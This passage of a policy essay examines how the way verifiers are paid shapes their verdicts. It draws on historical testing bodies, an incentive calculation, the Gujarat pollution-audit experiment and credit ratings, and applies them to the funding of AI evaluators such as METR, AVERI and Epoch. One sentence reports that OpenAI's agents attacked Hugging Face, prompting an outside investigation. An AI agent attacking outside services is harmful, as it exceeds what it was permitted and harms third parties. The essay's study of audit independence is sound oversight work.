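| Good Housekeeping | Hearst, through advertising | Hearst | Possible, but the seal was for advertisers | Not normally | The magazine, by refusing advertisements | The seal became a promise of a refund |
| Consumers' Research and Consumers Union | Subscribers | The founder's circle at the first, an elected board at the second | Yes | Yes | Buyers | The first stopped testing; the second became Consumer Reports |
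| Underwriters Laboratories | Insurers, then manufacturers | Insurers at first, now the company's management | Rarely | Not normally | Insurers, inspectors and building codes | Testing moved to a for-profit company in 2012 |

The verifiers that lasted had backers who would lose if a bad product passed. Consumers Union's subscribers would have wasted money on bad products, and insurers would have paid for fires. The Bureau of Chemistry had a legal duty that continued after its chief left. By contrast, the American Medical Association and Good Housekeeping relied on advertising from the companies they judged, and both stopped certifying that the advertised products had passed a test.

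Underwriters Laboratories has operated on manufacturers' fees for about a century, so a testing body could survive on sellers' money. The Association's freedom to test and publish did not guarantee that its testing programmes would last, because its leaders could close one whenever they chose and no law required them to replace it.

Five cases are too few to separate these causes, especially as the bodies tested different things. People can agree much more easily on whether a switch catches fire than on whether a tonic cures catarrh, and this may have helped Underwriters Laboratories as much as the insurers did. Government also took over some private work, so a body could stop testing because it had succeeded. These five bodies left archives, court records or successors that still exist. The commercial laboratories that sold favorable certificates to patent-medicine makers mostly left none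 of these, so the comparison probably makes early verifiers look more durable and more honest than they were. Survival is also a poor measure of quality, because a verifier that never upsets anyone can last a long time.

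## Who pays the verifier, and what payment does to the verdict

In most audits, the company being audited chooses and pays its own checker, an arrangement called "auditee pays". Underwriters Laboratories also lives on fees from the companies it checks. Whether a verifier stays honest when those companies fund it depends partly on what it would lose by reporting a failure and what it would lose by hiding one.

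### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's safeguard does not work. If the auditor reports the failure, there is a probability p that the developer will hire someone else next year and the auditor will lose future fees F. Reporting therefore costs the auditor pF on average. If the auditor hides the failure, there is a probability q that it will come out anyway and cost the auditor R in penalties, damaged reputation and lost clients. Hiding it therefore costs qR on average, so reporting is the better financial choice only when qR is greater than pF.

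The table is only an illustration. It sets F at $10 million and R at $30 million, and assumes that re-testing covers one audit in five and always exposes a hidden failure.

| Arrangement | p | q | Cost of honesty (pF) | Cost of hiding (qR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | 50% | 5% | $5.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Common fund pays, but developer chooses | 50% | 5% | $5.0 million | $1.5 million |
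| Random assignment | 5% | 5% | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Developer chooses, with re-testing | 50% | 24% | $5.0 million | $7.2 million |
| Random assignment and re-testing | 5% | 24% | $0.5 million | $7.2 million |

When the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor is $3.5 million better off hiding the failure than reporting it. The chance of discovery would have to rise from 5 per cent to about 17 per cent before reporting it became more profitable. Random assignment makes the auditor less likely to lose business for reporting a failure, because the developer can no longer drop an auditor it dislikes, and re-testing raises the chance that a hidden failure is discovered.

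Under pooled payment, a common fund pays the auditor, so the developer can't withhold the fee or add a bonus for a favorable report. But if the developer still chooses the auditor, an unfavorable report puts the auditor's future work at as much risk as before. A generous flat fee from the fund can also give auditors more to lose if they are struck off the list of approved auditors.

A developer could still offer a secret payment, but combining the reforms makes this more expensive. To change the auditor's verdict, the developer would have to pay more than qR − pF, which is $1 million under random assignment alone and $6.7 million with re-testing as well.

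The calculation assumes that the auditor weighs the profit from lying. Some psychologists argue that bias is mostly unconscious, and that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. If so, changing how auditors are paid might achieve little. An experiment in India tested this.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. An auditor could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for filing a false report.

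Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). Plants that reported a payment put it at about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors cannot have taken all the required readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. The sample was all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes at once:

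- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees an audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end, the researchers also had the colleges check some of the plants under the old system. They found that 29 per cent of the audit readings at these plants falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low readings. Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 80 per cent less common, a fall of 23 percentage points.

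Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms reported more truthfully for the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The result is also evidence that incentives can overcome an auditor's bias.

About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system. The drop was modest compared with the usual variation between plants, but most of it came from the dirtiest ones. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most from an honest report.

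Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each of the four changes contributed. They have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, but that evidence does not come from random assignment. Around 30 per cent of plants submitted no audit in a given year, though the rates were similar in the two groups. The check on the old system was not fully random, because the researchers gave priority to audit firms that worked under both systems. They also raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment does not show how auditors would behave if the industry paid into the fund and had a say in running it.

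AI audits will be harder to re-test than Gujarat's pollution audits. A college could re-measure the same gas at the same chimney about ten days later and compare it with a legal limit, but AI has few agreed limits and a model may have changed by then. The Gujarat results are still a reason to worry about Illinois's audit law. The law's wording, quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), lets the company choose its auditor, as Gujarat's old system did. Gujarat also had rules meant to prevent conflicts of interest.

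### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Some charge the companies that issue the debt, and others charge investors who use the ratings. In a 2011 study that Duflo and colleagues summarise, Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that one agency of each kind gave to the same companies. The gap between the two ratings was wider where the agency paid by issuers plausibly had more business at stake.

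If the agencies differed only in their methods, we would not expect the gap to depend on the business at stake, so this pattern suggests a link between the financial tie and the verdict. The evidence is weaker than that from the Gujarat experiment, because nobody assigned the agencies at random, and companies that bring an agency a lot of business may also be harder to rate.

In another study from the same year, Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged bundles of debt called CDOs more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. The difference between the teams' assessments also predicted later downgrades, so the agency already employed people who judged the risk better. A similar study for AI would compare an evaluator's internal notes with its published report.

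In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree that issuers would pay for ratings upfront. This protects an agency's fee for the current rating, but the agency can still lose the issuer's next job.

### Who funds AI evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, developers ran 68 per cent themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some had received money from developers they helped to evaluate. A small group of foundations, companies and governments supplied much of the funding, which was significantly more concentrated than chance would explain.

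The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Brundage and colleagues point out, for example, that Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them. Readers therefore can't trace those testers' funding from its system cards. Counting citations also gives a quick multiple-choice test the same weight as a month of expert attacks, and misses outside work that developers choose not to cite.

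Evaluators with the same few funders may all study the same dangers and neglect others. This is a more likely problem than wrong results, which shared funding does not cause.

### The rules at METR and AVERI

METR's ban on company money also covers donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct, according to its *Why donate?*. This is stricter than its earlier policy. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, a fundraising appeal for METR, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

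METR's funding now comes mainly from gifts by foundations and individuals. It also receives some public money, from the UK AI Security Institute and through a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts nothing from AI developers except access and free use of their models. This makes hiring harder, because METR competes with developers for staff and they can pay far more.

A verifier that takes no fees can still depend on the companies it checks, because they can refuse it access next time. In the calculation above, F would then stand for the value of future access. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for strong working relationships with companies had affected how it designed the project and some of its judgements.

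It let Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI withdraw without public notice, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR stands by its conclusions, and the published report did not need the companies' approval. Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is also good editing. But an evaluator that did not need the companies' goodwill might have kept investigating until it knew whether the claim was true.

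The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier developers and plans to run some trial audits itself. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, announced it in January 2026, saying that AI companies should not grade their own homework (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). AVERI takes no cash from frontier developers but accepts credits for using their models, according to *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with him. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered such credits.

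Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* also lists several current and former employees of frontier AI companies among the donors. The current employees are not executives, and no single donor provides most of the money. METR, which has a similar purpose to AVERI, would refuse a gift from a current employee of one of these companies. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, would probably gain if more businesses bought audits. That gives it a reason to support AVERI's cause, but not to want a lenient verdict on any particular developer.

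### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

Epoch AI takes money from developers. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two more projects with OpenAI in 2026, one of them an audit of the benchmark's data. Google DeepMind and xAI have engaged Epoch to evaluate models.

FrontierMath compares OpenAI's models with those of its competitors, so OpenAI had an interest in the results. A sponsor could gain an advantage without altering any scores, for instance by seeing questions its rivals cannot, or by steering the test towards subjects its models are good at. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* notes that the boundary between developing an evaluation and conducting it is sometimes unclear.

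Epoch AI says it seeks full editorial independence when choosing partners and gives priority to work it can publish. It promises to disclose corporate sponsorship and any agreement that gives companies access to data. It also aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that donations don't subsidise its clients.

These rules are sensible, but disclosure only gives readers a reason to be careful. If a company has seen some of the questions, a fair comparison needs questions it has not seen. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that it would then have more money in the situations where its work mattered most. The shares give it a small financial interest in the industry's success, a kind of interest that METR's funding rules do not mention.

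Epoch probably depends more on one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), than on OpenAI. The donations Epoch lists with amounts add up to about $50 million, and about $48 million of that (96 per cent) came from Coefficient. The list leaves out gifts below $70,000, and Epoch does not publish its contract fees, so Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income must be lower.

### Do the donors own AI companies?

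Critics of this funding ask where the foundations' money comes from. Most of Coefficient's comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025, was also an early investor in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. An investor in Anthropic could profit if an evaluator were lenient with the company or especially harsh on its competitors.

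Tax filings give the objection only limited support. Moskovitz and Tuna give largely through the Good Ventures Foundation, which had $7.94 billion in assets in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. That total does not show whether any of the money is in Anthropic. The foundation's tax returns, such as its *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023, also cover its own assets, not shares that Moskovitz or Tuna might own personally. The early investment is a real tie, but these totals do not show how large it is now. Donors could settle the question by publishing their holdings in any company their grantees evaluate.

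The filings are better evidence of how unstable this income can be. Redwood Research, a non-profit that tests AI safety methods, reported $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years. Part of the drop in revenue may be due to bookkeeping, since charities often record a multi-year grant all at once.

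In November 2025, Coefficient awarded Redwood about $36.6 million. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that OpenAI later brought in Redwood and METR to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Coefficient is also a principal supporter of FAR.AI, which tests models' safeguards, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). If Coefficient changed its priorities, several evaluators could run short of money at the same time.

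Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, answered the charge by saying, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He argues that philanthropy can pay for safeguards sooner than governments can, and that AI companies should not regulate themselves. The evaluators mainly reply that donors do not control their findings. METR can add that it has many donors, and Coefficient is not among those it names.

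No public evidence shows that any of these donors has softened a finding about Anthropic. The donors' interests are less direct than those of a Gujarat factory, which could dismiss its auditor over one bad report. A fair test would compare how evaluators funded by Anthropic's investors and evaluators without that funding treat Anthropic and its competitors.

The problem may grow as AI companies sell shares to the public. TNW reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away a tenth of that each year would mean $37 billion a year. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 but expected to give $250 million in 2026, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

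TNW argues that a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for checking AI just when checks were most needed. That argument does not yet fit Coefficient well, because its money comes mostly from Facebook, but it would apply to an evaluator that depended on gifts of OpenAI or Anthropic shares.

### Other ways to pay

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Anthropic has also said it would prefer a pooled fund to its contract with Accenture. A pooled fund would stop one company from cutting off an auditor that criticised it, but auditors would then depend on the fund's managers. If the companies appointed those managers, the fund could protect the whole industry from unwelcome findings. The fund would also be vulnerable to members leaving, as a voluntary standards body is,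 so companies would need to be legally required to pay.

When a government pays the verifier, the companies have no control over the money. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR has about 21 to 50 staff, according to Brundage and colleagues. But a government institute faces political pressure, can lose its budget, and has to compete with AI companies' salaries. Berger said both the British and American institutes had struggled to keep staff.

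Governments could let developers keep paying auditors but have a regulator assign them. This would address the risk of losing a client after a bad report, the largest problem in the worked example. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety. A random draw could also assign biosecurity experts to investigate whether a model was deceptive. A regulator would probably have to draw from a short list for each kind of risk, and auditors would then have a reason to please whoever kept the list.

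Insurers might be better clients because they pay for losses, which is why fire insurers wanted honest tests from Underwriters Laboratories. But an insurance policy has a limit. If the limit is $500 million, a $10 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $500 million one. Insurers may also refuse to cover AI risks at all, in which case they don't need an audit.

Verifiers funded by subscriptions would answer to the people who use their results, as Consumers Union did. Hospitals or banks could pay for reports on the models they intend to buy, much as investors pay for some credit ratings. These customers want to know whether a model will fail them, but they have less reason to pay for research on how it might harm strangers. Few would subscribe if verifiers published their reports free, but limiting the reports to subscribers would keep the findings from the public.

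Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model because there is little evidence about which would work, but the Gujarat results support trying several reforms together. For example, a regulator could assign the auditors, pay them from a levy, and have a different team repeat a random fifth of their tests. The second team would need the same access to the model as the first, so the law would have to require developers to admit both.
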